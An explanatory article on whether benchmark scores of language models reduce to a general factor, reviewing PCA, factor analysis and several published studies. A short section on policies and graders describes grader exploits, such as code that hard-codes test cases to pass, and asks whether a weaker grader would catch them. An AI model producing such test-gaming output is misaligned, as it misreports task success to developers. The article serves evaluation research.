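# Are Language Model Capabilities Low-Dimensional, and Do Grader Exploits Live in What Is Left Over?

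## What does it mean to say that capabilities have few dimensions?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Researchers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They cover school mathematics, programming, law, medicine, reading and many other subjects. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a long list of scores may hold much less information than its length suggests. Capabilities are low-dimensional if a few numbers per model, perhaps only one, can reproduce most of the differences between models' scores across all the benchmarks.

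Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He proposed a single quantity, *g*, for "general intelligence", to explain the correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models, with benchmarks as the tests and models as the test-takers. Krakauer also distinguishes a statistical regularity in a table of scores from a single capacity that causes it, since discussions of general intelligence often confuse the two. Principal component analysis and factor analysis, the two standard methods, can establish only the regularity.

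### The score matrix

Both methods start from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 75 |
| E | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| F | 70 | 60 | 80 |

Scores generally rise down each column, but A beats B at mathematics, C beats D at coding, and E beats F at reading. The correlation between two columns, a number from −1 to 1, measures how closely they move together. In this table it is 0.89 for every pair. Someone who knew only a model's approximate position in the table could guess all three of its scores fairly well, but would miss these reversals.

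Real score matrices are larger and messier. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built one with 60 models and 44 tasks. Krakauer gathered published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the cells are filled because early benchmarks drop out of use before late models appear. Only 19 of the 39 models had scores on all five benchmarks in a core set.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

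Principal component analysis replaces the columns of the table with weighted sums of them. The first sum varies as much as possible between models. Each later sum varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) give the standard account in *Principal component analysis*.

The analyst first standardises each score by subtracting the column's average and dividing by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its scores spread. In the invented table, the mathematics scores span 50 points and the reading scores only 25, so without this step mathematics would count for more merely because of its scale. After standardising, model F's 70 in mathematics and model E's 85 in reading both become 1.34, meaning 1.34 standard deviations above the column's average.

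Next comes the correlation matrix, R, a square table that holds the correlation between every pair of benchmarks and has 1s down its diagonal.

The third step is to find the eigenvalues of R. If **a** is a list of weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1, then the weighted sum of standardised scores has variance **a**′R**a**. The first principal component uses the weights that maximise this variance, and each later component uses the weights that maximise it among lists orthogonal to the earlier ones. These lists all satisfy R**a** = λ**a**, which means that multiplying the list by R only stretches it by a factor λ. Each list is an eigenvector of R, and its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of its weighted sum, so the first principal component has the largest eigenvalue.

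Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the total variance across K benchmarks is K, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues. A component's share of the variance is therefore its eigenvalue divided by K. The invented table has eigenvalues of 2.77, 0.11 and 0.11, so its first component accounts for 2.77/3, or 92%, of the variance.

The weights, called the component's loadings, express how strongly each benchmark depends on it. Jolliffe and Cadima note that the overall sign of the loadings is arbitrary, and different software may flip it, but the pattern of signs is informative. If all or nearly all benchmarks load on the first component with the same sign, a model that scores high on the component tends to score high on everything, and in that sense the component is a general factor.

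A component that accounts for little of the variance can still capture the distinction a researcher needs. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine measurements load on it with the same sign, so it amounts to overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it describes shape. Shape separates a compact cluster of teeth, which probably come from one species, from a looser group that seems to belong to a related animal.

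### When all benchmarks correlate equally

One special case makes the arithmetic transparent. Suppose that every pair among K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r. da Silva, Mihara and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions and Order Parameters in Correlation Matrices*, derive the eigenvalues in a few lines. The correlation matrix is R = (1 − r)I + rJ, where I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and J consists entirely of 1s. Multiplying a list of equal weights by J stretches it by K, so multiplying it by R stretches it by (1 − r) + Kr, which is 1 + (K − 1)r. Multiplying any list of weights that sums to zero by J gives zero, which leaves an eigenvalue of 1 − r. There are K − 1 independent lists of that kind. The first component's share of the variance is therefore

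(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If every pair of ten benchmarks correlates at r = 0.7, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the first component explains 73% of the variance. Each of the other nine explains 3%.

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 benchmarks | 53% | 67% | 80% | 93% |
| 5 benchmarks | 44% | 60% | 76% | 92% |
| 10 benchmarks | 37% | 55% | 73% | 91% |
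| 50 benchmarks | 31% | 51% | 71% | 90% |

The formula can also be written r + (1 − r)/K, which shows that the first component's share always exceeds r and falls towards it as benchmarks are added. Using only a few benchmarks therefore makes the first component look larger. When benchmarks have similar correlations, a large first component and a high average correlation are nearly the same fact. For example, Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.71 among five benchmarks after removing the trend over release dates. The formula then gives 77%, the same share that the full analysis found.

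Real correlations are unequal, but the result does not depend much on that. Equal weights always produce a sum with variance 1 + (K − 1) times the average correlation, and the first component's variance is at least that large. *Generic Features in the Spectral Decomposition of Correlation Matrices* (2021) gives lower bounds for the first eigenvalue in terms of the average and the spread of the correlations. It also notes that correlations averaging zero but varying widely force a large first eigenvalue. The first component may then have positive loadings on some benchmarks and negative loadings on others, so a high share of variance is weak evidence for a general factor until someone has checked the signs of the loadings.

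*A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) points out that when three or more variables are all equally correlated, there are infinitely many equally good choices for the components after the first. "Mathematics against coding" would then be no more natural a second dimension than any other contrast. Leftover structure appears only where the correlations are unequal, for example where two coding benchmarks correlate more closely with each other than with the rest.

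### Factor analysis, and what belongs to one benchmark alone

Principal component analysis uses all the variance in the table, including luck and the quirks of single benchmarks. Factor analysis instead models each standardised score as a sum of a few common factors, each multiplied by the benchmark's loading on it, plus a term that belongs to that benchmark alone. Maimon and colleagues write the resulting correlation matrix as R = ΛΛ′ + Ψ, where Λ is the table of loadings and Ψ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. So the correlation between two different benchmarks must come entirely from the common factors. With a single factor, it is the product of their two loadings.

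A benchmark's communality is the sum of its squared loadings, which is the portion of its variance that the common factors explain. Its uniqueness is the remainder, 1 minus the communality. If there is only one factor and a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on it, the benchmark's communality is 0.64 and its uniqueness is 0.36.

In the earlier example of ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, a single factor fits the correlations exactly, with a loading of √0.7, or about 0.84, for each benchmark. Each benchmark has a communality of 0.7 and a uniqueness of 0.3, so the common factor accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 73% for the first principal component. The extra three points are the (1 − r)/K term in the formula, which comes from unique variance included in the weighted sum. With three benchmarks, the gap would be ten points.

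Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes principal component analysis as a factor model with the error term set to zero. If some models fail a benchmark because it demands an odd answer format, factor analysis can assign that failure to the error term, while principal component analysis has to include it in the components. Maimon and colleagues ran both methods on the same 60 models and found limited agreement beyond the strongest dimension. The choice of method therefore seems to matter less for the general factor than for the weaker dimensions, which are the ones in dispute when the question is about specific skill.

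Papers report loadings on two different scales, which makes them hard to compare. In factor analysis with uncorrelated factors, a loading is the correlation between a benchmark and a factor, so 0.9 is strong. In principal component analysis, the squared loadings on a component usually add up to 1 across benchmarks. Five equal loadings would then each be 0.447, so Krakauer's five, which lie between 0.44 and 0.46, are nearly equal. The component's eigenvalue is 4.5, and multiplying the loadings by its square root converts them to correlations of about 0.95.

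A benchmark's uniqueness combines measurement noise, which would change if researchers retested the models with fresh questions, and real skill that only that benchmark draws on, which would show up again. Researchers cannot separate the two using a single table of scores. Maimon and colleagues treat uniqueness as task-specific noise, which is reasonable for their purpose of finding skills that many tasks share. Residual variance, meaning whatever the general factor leaves unexplained, is broader than uniqueness because it also includes skills that a group of benchmarks shares, such as general coding ability. Residual skill is the repeatable part of residual variance.

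### Choosing the number of factors

A table with K benchmarks has K principal components, so someone must decide how many to keep. The crudest method is to keep enough to reach a fixed percentage of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% as a common but subjective cut-off. By that standard, ten benchmarks have one dimension if every pair correlates at 0.7, but more than one at a slightly lower correlation of 0.6, where the first component explains 64% of the variance.

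The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. The average eigenvalue is 1, so such a component holds more variance than a single benchmark. But the rule can keep components that reflect only chance, because even columns of random numbers show small accidental correlations in a finite sample, and these push some eigenvalues above 1. Da Silva and colleagues give the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues in large tables as (1 + √(K/M))², for K variables and M observations. That edge is about 3.4 for a table with 44 tasks and 60 models, the size of the one Maimon and colleagues built.

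The comparison is slightly unfair because real factors account for part of the variance, which leaves less for noise. If they account for half, the edge falls to roughly 1.7, still well above the Kaiser rule's cutoff of 1. Maimon and colleagues arrived at eight factors by combining that rule with an 85% threshold, but their stability checks are better evidence for eight. All eight factors reappeared when they dropped 30% of the models at random, whereas fitting only six or seven merged or lost some of the skills. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

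Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, tests whether components are larger than chance would produce. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the random eigenvalue of the same rank. Kearns applied the method to 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and it indicated five factors. In the prediction experiments on the same data, a single principal component always held at least 73% of the variance. Krakauer applied parallel analysis to the detrended scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and could keep only one component.

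These findings are compatible. Parallel analysis tests whether a factor can be distinguished from noise. With thousands of models it detects even small factors, but with 19 models a second factor would have to be large to be detected. The benchmarks also differ, so sample size may not be the whole explanation, but finding only one factor in a small sample is weak evidence that there are no others.

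A more practical test is to predict held-out scores. The analyst hides some of the scores, predicts them from one factor, then two, then three, and chooses the number of factors that gives the lowest error. Factors that only fit noise make the predictions worse. Kearns reports that Ruan and colleagues got their best results with three components, using seven benchmarks and 77 models. The result depends on which scores are being predicted, because a real factor that matters only for legal questions will not help predict coding scores.

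Effective dimension need not be a whole number. Krakauer measures it by the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The ratio equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and K when all K components account for equal shares. Ten benchmarks with pairwise correlations of 0.7 give 100/54.1, or about 1.85. The ratio is useful for tracking change, but the large eigenvalues dominate it, so it can stay near 1 even when the remaining components include a small, real skill.

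### Policies, graders and exploits

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, they give a model a task, score its attempt, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being scored, in training or in testing, is called the policy, and whatever assigns the scores is called the grader. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, a second language model, or a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

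Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the grader is a test suite that tries 1996, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A correct function passes. A function that returns "yes" for 1996 and 2024 and "no" for everything else also passes, although it is wrong about 2028. This second function is a grader exploit, an output that earns a high score without doing what the task intended. The definition applies regardless of how the output came about, so it also covers a function that a careless programmer writes in good faith, such as one that returns "yes" for every year divisible by four, which would pass but be wrong about 1900.

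A more capable grader, such as a language model that reads the code, might notice the two hard-coded years. Whether it does depends on how its abilities compare with the policy's. If capability has one dimension, subtracting the grader's general score from the policy's measures how far one outmatches the other on every kind of task. (This works only for graders that are themselves models, because a test suite has no row in the score matrix.) If there are more dimensions, the subtraction may mislead. In the invented table, model D is ahead of model C on the first component, which holds 92% of the variance, yet C is ten points better at coding. A developer who picked D to grade C's programs because of its higher general score would have chosen the weaker coder. In a real example from Maimon and colleagues, two models have ratings of 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between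 anonymous answers, but their profiles across the eight skills differ substantially.

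## How much of the variation in benchmark scores does one factor explain?

Published estimates of the variance explained by one factor range from about half to about 90%. Researchers find a general factor in almost every large score matrix, but the share of variance it explains depends on which benchmarks they include, how they fill in missing scores, and whether they count all the variance or only the part that benchmarks share.

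### The first factor analyses

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tasks for testing models in a standardised way. The models had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training. None came out after January 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

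The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that weighs fit against simplicity selected three factors, which together accounted for 82% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of text). Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, and the loadings imply 31% for reasoning and 17% for language modelling.

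This study, which people cite as evidence for three abilities, also contains a large general dimension, and the 33% understates that dimension's share of the variance. After extracting factors, analysts usually rotate them, replacing them with combinations that reproduce the correlations equally well but are easier to interpret, because each loads heavily on only some of the tasks. Rotation divides the general dimension among the new factors, which makes them correlate. The correlations were 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. The average correlation among the 27 tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component must hold at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance.

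The evidence for the three factors is weak. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 means that a factor model reproduces the correlations perfectly. Kearns gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while the next model scored 1.04 and most of the others scored below zero. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor largely reflects how they differed from the rest. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and got nearly the same factors. But they used the same 29 models, so the repeat provides little evidence about whether the factors would appear in others.

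Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were close copies of one another, so the main analysis kept only 591. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave very similar results. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaging 0.73.

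Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge. Fitting that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis, the comparison with random tables, indicated a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. It scored 0.814 on the Tucker–Lewis index, another measure of fit, below their threshold of 0.95.

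Ilić and Gignac eventually used a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor, and the reading and knowledge tests also depend on a second factor that is independent of the first. The model also allowed extra correlation within three pairs of very similar tests. Its fit score was 0.977. Because they built the model after seeing where simpler ones failed, this good fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the model in advance.

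The squared loadings on the general factor add up to 7.87, and dividing by the twelve tests gives 65.6%, which other researchers quote as 66%. Some later papers credit the same work with 85%, but that number comes from a 2023 preprint by Ilić alone, which used different models and tests. The journal article also contains an 85%, but it is the proportion of the original models that were left out of the main sample.

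The paper compares this result with human test scores, which typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor that explains 40% to 50% of the variance. It suggests that language models produce a stronger factor partly because their scores are more reliable, since a model can answer ten thousand questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, lower than the 0.73 across all the tests but still well above the human figure. The paper also acknowledges that its tests were similar to one another and included no spatial tasks, which may have inflated the general factor.

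### Analyses of newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial and open models. Parallel analysis again indicated one factor. It accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

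The 75% figure comes from principal axis factoring, which looks for factors only in the variance that benchmarks share, so it excludes the unique variance that inflates a first principal component. It implies a typical loading of about 0.87, the square root of 0.75. Every benchmark's loading is at least 0.76, so each shares at least 58% of its variance (0.76²) with the factor.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, instead measured agreement between pairs of benchmarks. It used rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's full write-up gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17, while its newsletter gives 15.

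Some of these correlations rest on very little data, because Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks rank five models identically, swapping two neighbouring models on one of them lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, a drop almost as large as the gap between 0.79 and 0.68. Taking the median over many pairs reduces this problem but does not correct for selective testing, where developers or evaluators run a benchmark only on certain models.

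Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a much lower figure from a principal component analysis of similar data, with the first component explaining about half the variance. Its weights were all positive, and most of the large ones fell between 0.19 and 0.30, so it qualifies as a general factor. The second component explained barely more variance than expected by chance, and it roughly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's.

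How Epoch AI prepared that matrix affects how the result should be interpreted. It kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. It used the best score when a model had scores at several reasoning settings. It then transformed the scores and estimated the missing ones from the five most similar models.

### The figures side by side

Outside these studies, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explains about 80% of the variation in scores on seven benchmarks, according to Kearns. In Krakauer's core set of five benchmarks, the first component explains 90% before any correction for release date. An asterisk marks a value derived from the published figures but not reported in them.

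| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of the general dimension | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three rotated factors, 82% together | At least 58%* | 0.56 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | 66% | 0.73 |
| Ruan and colleagues, reported by Kearns | 77 | 7 | Principal components | About 80% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% | About 0.87* |
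| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% | About 0.75* |
| Epoch AI, correlations | At least 5 per pair | 15 | Rank correlations | About 75%* | 0.73 (median) |
| Epoch AI, components | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | Principal components, gaps filled | About 50% | Below 0.5* |

The 75% figure for Epoch's correlations is a rough conversion that treats every pair of benchmarks as having a correlation of 0.73. It puts two analyses by the same organisation on the same scale, where they differ by about 25 percentage points.

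### Why the share runs from half to 90%

**Choice of benchmarks.** The general factor is larger when the benchmarks are similar. If ten benchmarks all correlated at 0.79, Epoch's median within a category, the first component would explain 81% of the variance. At 0.68, the median across categories, it would explain 71%. Less conventional tests can lower that share much further. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a visual version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the pattern in a grid and fills in the missing cell. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. That estimate is very imprecise because it is based on ten models at most, but it illustrates how a factor that dominates one set of benchmarks might matter much less in another.

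Epoch's component analysis also covered an unusually varied set of benchmarks, including video questions and tasks in which a model operates a computer. Text-based science and coding tests had the largest weights on the first component, and the video and computer-use benchmarks had smaller ones.

Filling in missing scores can greatly raise or lower the share of variance that the first component explains. Suppose again that ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.7, so the first component explains 73% of the variance, and that half the scores are missing at random. If the analyst replaces each missing score with the benchmark's average, the replacements carry no information about which models are strong. Every correlation halves to 0.35, and the first component's share falls to 42%.

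Now suppose the analyst has a perfect estimate of the general factor and fills each gap with the score it predicts. The filled cells contain none of the benchmark's unique variance, so each benchmark keeps its shared variance of 0.7 but only half of its unique variance of 0.3. Its total variance is 0.85, and the correlation between any two benchmarks rises to 0.7/0.85, or 0.82. The first component now explains 84% of the variance, compared with 42% earlier for the same models and benchmarks.

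Epoch's nearest-neighbour method lies between these extremes. It strengthens the general factor when a model's neighbours resemble it, because the filled scores then follow the factor closely. If the matrix is so sparse that the neighbours are poor matches, the filled scores move towards the average and weaken the factor. The correlation analysis avoided this problem by using only models with scores on both benchmarks in a pair.

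**Raw or transformed scores.** Percentage scores bunch up near 0 and 100, which can make benchmarks that measure the same ability look less related than they are. For example, five models might score 26.9, 73.1, 95.3, 99.3 and 99.9 on an easy benchmark, and 0.1, 0.7, 4.7, 26.9 and 73.1 on a hard one. Both benchmarks rank the models identically, but the Pearson correlation between them is only 0.56, because the easy one mainly separates the weak models and the hard one mainly separates the strong ones.

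The logit transformation corrects for this by replacing a proportion p with ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends. The easy scores become −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the hard ones −7, −5, −3, −1 and 1, so the correlation is exactly 1. But the transformation also stretches small errors. Moving from 98% to 99% counts as much as moving from 50% to 67%, although the first change may come from a single question in a hundred.

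Rank correlations avoid both difficulties, which is one reason to trust Epoch's 0.73 as a measure of how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch used logits for its component analysis, so bunched scores are unlikely to explain the low figure from that analysis.

**Total or shared variance.** A factor's share also depends on whether it is measured against the total variance or only the variance that the factors explain. In the bifactor model of Ilić and Gignac, the general factor accounts for 66% of the total variance. The reading and knowledge factor has an average loading of 0.50 on its six tests, which adds at least another 12.5 percentage points. The general factor therefore accounts for a little over four-fifths of the variance that the two factors explain together. In a principal component analysis of the same twelve tests, which have an average correlation of 0.73, the first component would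 account for at least 75% of the total variance. This is more than the general factor's 66% because the component includes some of the variance that the bifactor model assigns to reading, knowledge and individual tests.

The range of models also matters. Epoch AI points out that scores on a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will correlate with scores on almost any other benchmark, because models that far apart in time rank the same way on nearly every test.

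Differences in method therefore explain much of the spread, though dividing the gap between Epoch's two results among its causes would require rerunning the analysis. For conventional text benchmarks and a broad mix of models, a fair summary is that one factor explains 65% to 80% of the variation. Krakauer's 90% comes from only five benchmarks and includes the effect of release date. Epoch's 50% may be more accurate for a wider range of tasks, but it depends on an unknown number of estimated scores.

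### What a single factor claims

A single-factor result describes differences between models. Models with a high overall standing tend to do better on each benchmark, so overall standing roughly predicts any one score. Weaknesses that all models share add nothing to the variance, so factor analysis cannot detect them. Haznitrama and colleagues can therefore report both a dominant general factor and failures on tasks that people find trivial.

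A factor that explains 66% of a test's variance still leaves large errors in predicting a model's score on that test. The typical error is √0.34, or about 0.58, of the test's standard deviation. In Ilić and Gignac's data the average standard deviation was 20 percentage points, so the typical error is about 12 points, and two models with identical general scores would typically differ by around 17 points on a given test. That is a wide margin for a developer who wants to know whether a grader can keep up with a policy at one particular task.

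The variance that the general factor leaves unexplained is not all noise. Ilić and Gignac published the internal consistency of each test, a measure of how well its questions agree with one another, and the average over the twelve tests is 0.91. Chance in the selection of questions therefore accounts for roughly 9% of the variance. The general factor leaves 34% unexplained, so about a quarter of the total variance comes from neither the general factor nor chance in the selection of questions. Some of that quarter may reflect real skill in reading or mathematics, and some may come from answer formats or from test questions that appeared in the training data, since those also affect scores consistently. A quarter is probably a little high, because Ilić and Gignac removed questions that did not agree with the rest of their test, which makes the tests look more consistent.

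Parallel analysis had indicated one factor for this table, but it can miss a strong connection between a few tests. The three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. No test had a loading above 0.96 on the general factor, so that factor could produce a correlation of at most 0.96², or 0.92, and something else must also connect the knowledge tests. The 156-model analysis, which also found a single factor, could have missed a similar connection.

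*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reaches a similar position for another set of leaderboard scores. A one-factor model fit adequately once it allowed certain benchmarks to correlate beyond what the factor explained. One of these extra correlations was negative. Language models that scored higher than the factor predicted on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, tended to score lower than predicted on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions. The paper argues against adding more factors because they would correlate almost perfectly with one another, but it concludes that task content still matters after accounting for the general factor.

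Kearns argues that to justify speaking of a separate mathematical ability, mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with tests of history or geography. Epoch AI's median correlations of 0.79 and 0.68, respectively, narrowly meet that standard. Epoch also combines its benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's rank correlation with its component benchmarks has a median of 0.90 but falls as low as 0.46. For that lowest benchmark, the index accounts for only 21% of the variation in models' ranks, even though the benchmark is one of its inputs.

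## Can a few numbers predict scores that were never measured?

Variance explained measures how well principal components fit scores the analyst already has. Adding a component never lowers it, even if that component only fits noise. It can also be high for random scores if the table is small. For example, once the analyst subtracts each benchmark's average, six models can differ along at most five independent directions, so the first two components must explain at least 40% of the variance.

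Predicting hidden scores is a harder test, because a factor that only fits noise raises the error. A few scattered scores are fairly easy to recover, because the model's results on similar benchmarks remain visible, but predicting strong models' scores from those of weak models is harder. A low error also means little without a baseline. If every model scores between 88 and 92 on a benchmark, guessing 90 every time, without using any factors, is never off by more than two points.

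### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a few factors to predict how stronger models would do on tasks outside the original table. They started from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. A scaling law normally covers one model family, a set of models built by the same recipe at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a law fitted to one family does not carry over to another. Most families also have only three to five members, too few to fit a curve reliably.

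Ruan and colleagues proposed that families differ only in this efficiency. Their theory has three equations. The first describes a model m by a short list of capability numbers, S_m, and treats its result on each standard benchmark i as a weighted sum of them:

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

Here γ_i holds the benchmark's loadings, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The second equation relates capability to training compute, C_m, within a family f:

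S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to each capability. The amount, set by θ_f, and the starting level, ν_f, differ between families. The third equation gives the model's error rate, E_m, on a downstream task, meaning whatever further task the researcher wants to predict:

logit(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Because the left side of the equation is the logit of the success rate, the success rate follows a logistic curve as capability grows. It stays low at first, climbs steeply, then levels off near 100%.

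Substituting the second equation into the third gives logit(E_m) ≈ (β · θ_f) log C_m + (β · ν_f + α), which is an ordinary scaling law for one family. The new claim is that the first and third equations don't depend on the family. Two models with the same capability numbers should do equally well on the downstream task, regardless of their family or training compute. Researchers can therefore include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is secret, in the analysis.

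The data covered 21 families of base models, 77 models in all, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The paper lists eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. Some experiments leave out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which may be why Kearns counts seven. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

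Ruan and colleagues kept three components for the predictions. In the main split, they fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30.

One group of tests used "emergent" tasks, on which weak models score near chance and stronger ones seem to improve suddenly. The four main examples were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The tests on the two arithmetic tasks used a compute limit one quarter as large and left GSM8K out of the inputs, because the prediction would otherwise have been trivial. The capability numbers predicted the stronger models' scores far more accurately than training compute did. With many models plotted, scores rose steeply but smoothly. With only five models spread over a huge range of compute, the same curves could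 easily look like jumps.

Ruan and colleagues also tested predictions on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. They held out the best 10% of models on each collection and predicted their scores. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but three comparisons are too few to show how often such predictions fail.

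Ruan and colleagues also predicted the benefit of two methods that improve a trained model's answers. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its intermediate steps, and self-consistency samples several such chains and takes the most common answer. They fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with and without each method, so the gap between the curves estimates the benefit at each level of capability. Curves fitted to weak models predicted the scores of strong ones well, and the benefit of chain-of-thought grew faster with capability than that of self-consistency.

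Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up. This is the best evidence, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to models that did not yet exist. All these models are now far behind the best ones, so the fitted curves themselves are of historical interest.

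The second and third components together explained only about 17% of the variance, but they improved the predictions in most experiments. On both collections of agent tasks, the fitted formula gave substantial weight to HumanEval, the programming benchmark. Programming accounted for a small share of the variance partly because only one of the eight benchmarks tested it.

### One number for ability and one for difficulty

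The Epoch Capabilities Index makes do with a single number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is now the model's ability, not its compute. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above it scores 95%. If the slope is 3, a model only one unit above the difficulty scores 95%.

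We can use the equation to compare models that have no benchmark in common. A model that scores 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1 has an estimated ability of 1, and a model that scores 50% on a benchmark with difficulty 2 has an estimated ability of 2. This works only if enough other models have scores on both benchmarks to place the benchmarks' difficulties on one scale.

Taking the logit of both sides gives logit(score) = α_b C_m − α_b D_b. This is a one-factor model in which the slope, α_b, is the benchmark's loading. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the analyst has to fix them by convention, as Epoch AI currently does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

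Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. R², the proportion of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Because the equation was fitted to these same scores, the averages measure variance explained, not accuracy on unmeasured scores.

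Comparing ability scores with time horizons comes closer to real prediction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take people before the model's success rate falls below a set level. Ho and colleagues related ability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, kept the rest for validation, and report an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks, used in place of the combined ability score, gave a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software repairs, had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

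Combining scores from many benchmarks predicted an outside measurement better than most of the benchmarks did alone. A general factor would have this effect, because a model's strengths and weaknesses specific to single benchmarks partly cancel out when the scores are combined.

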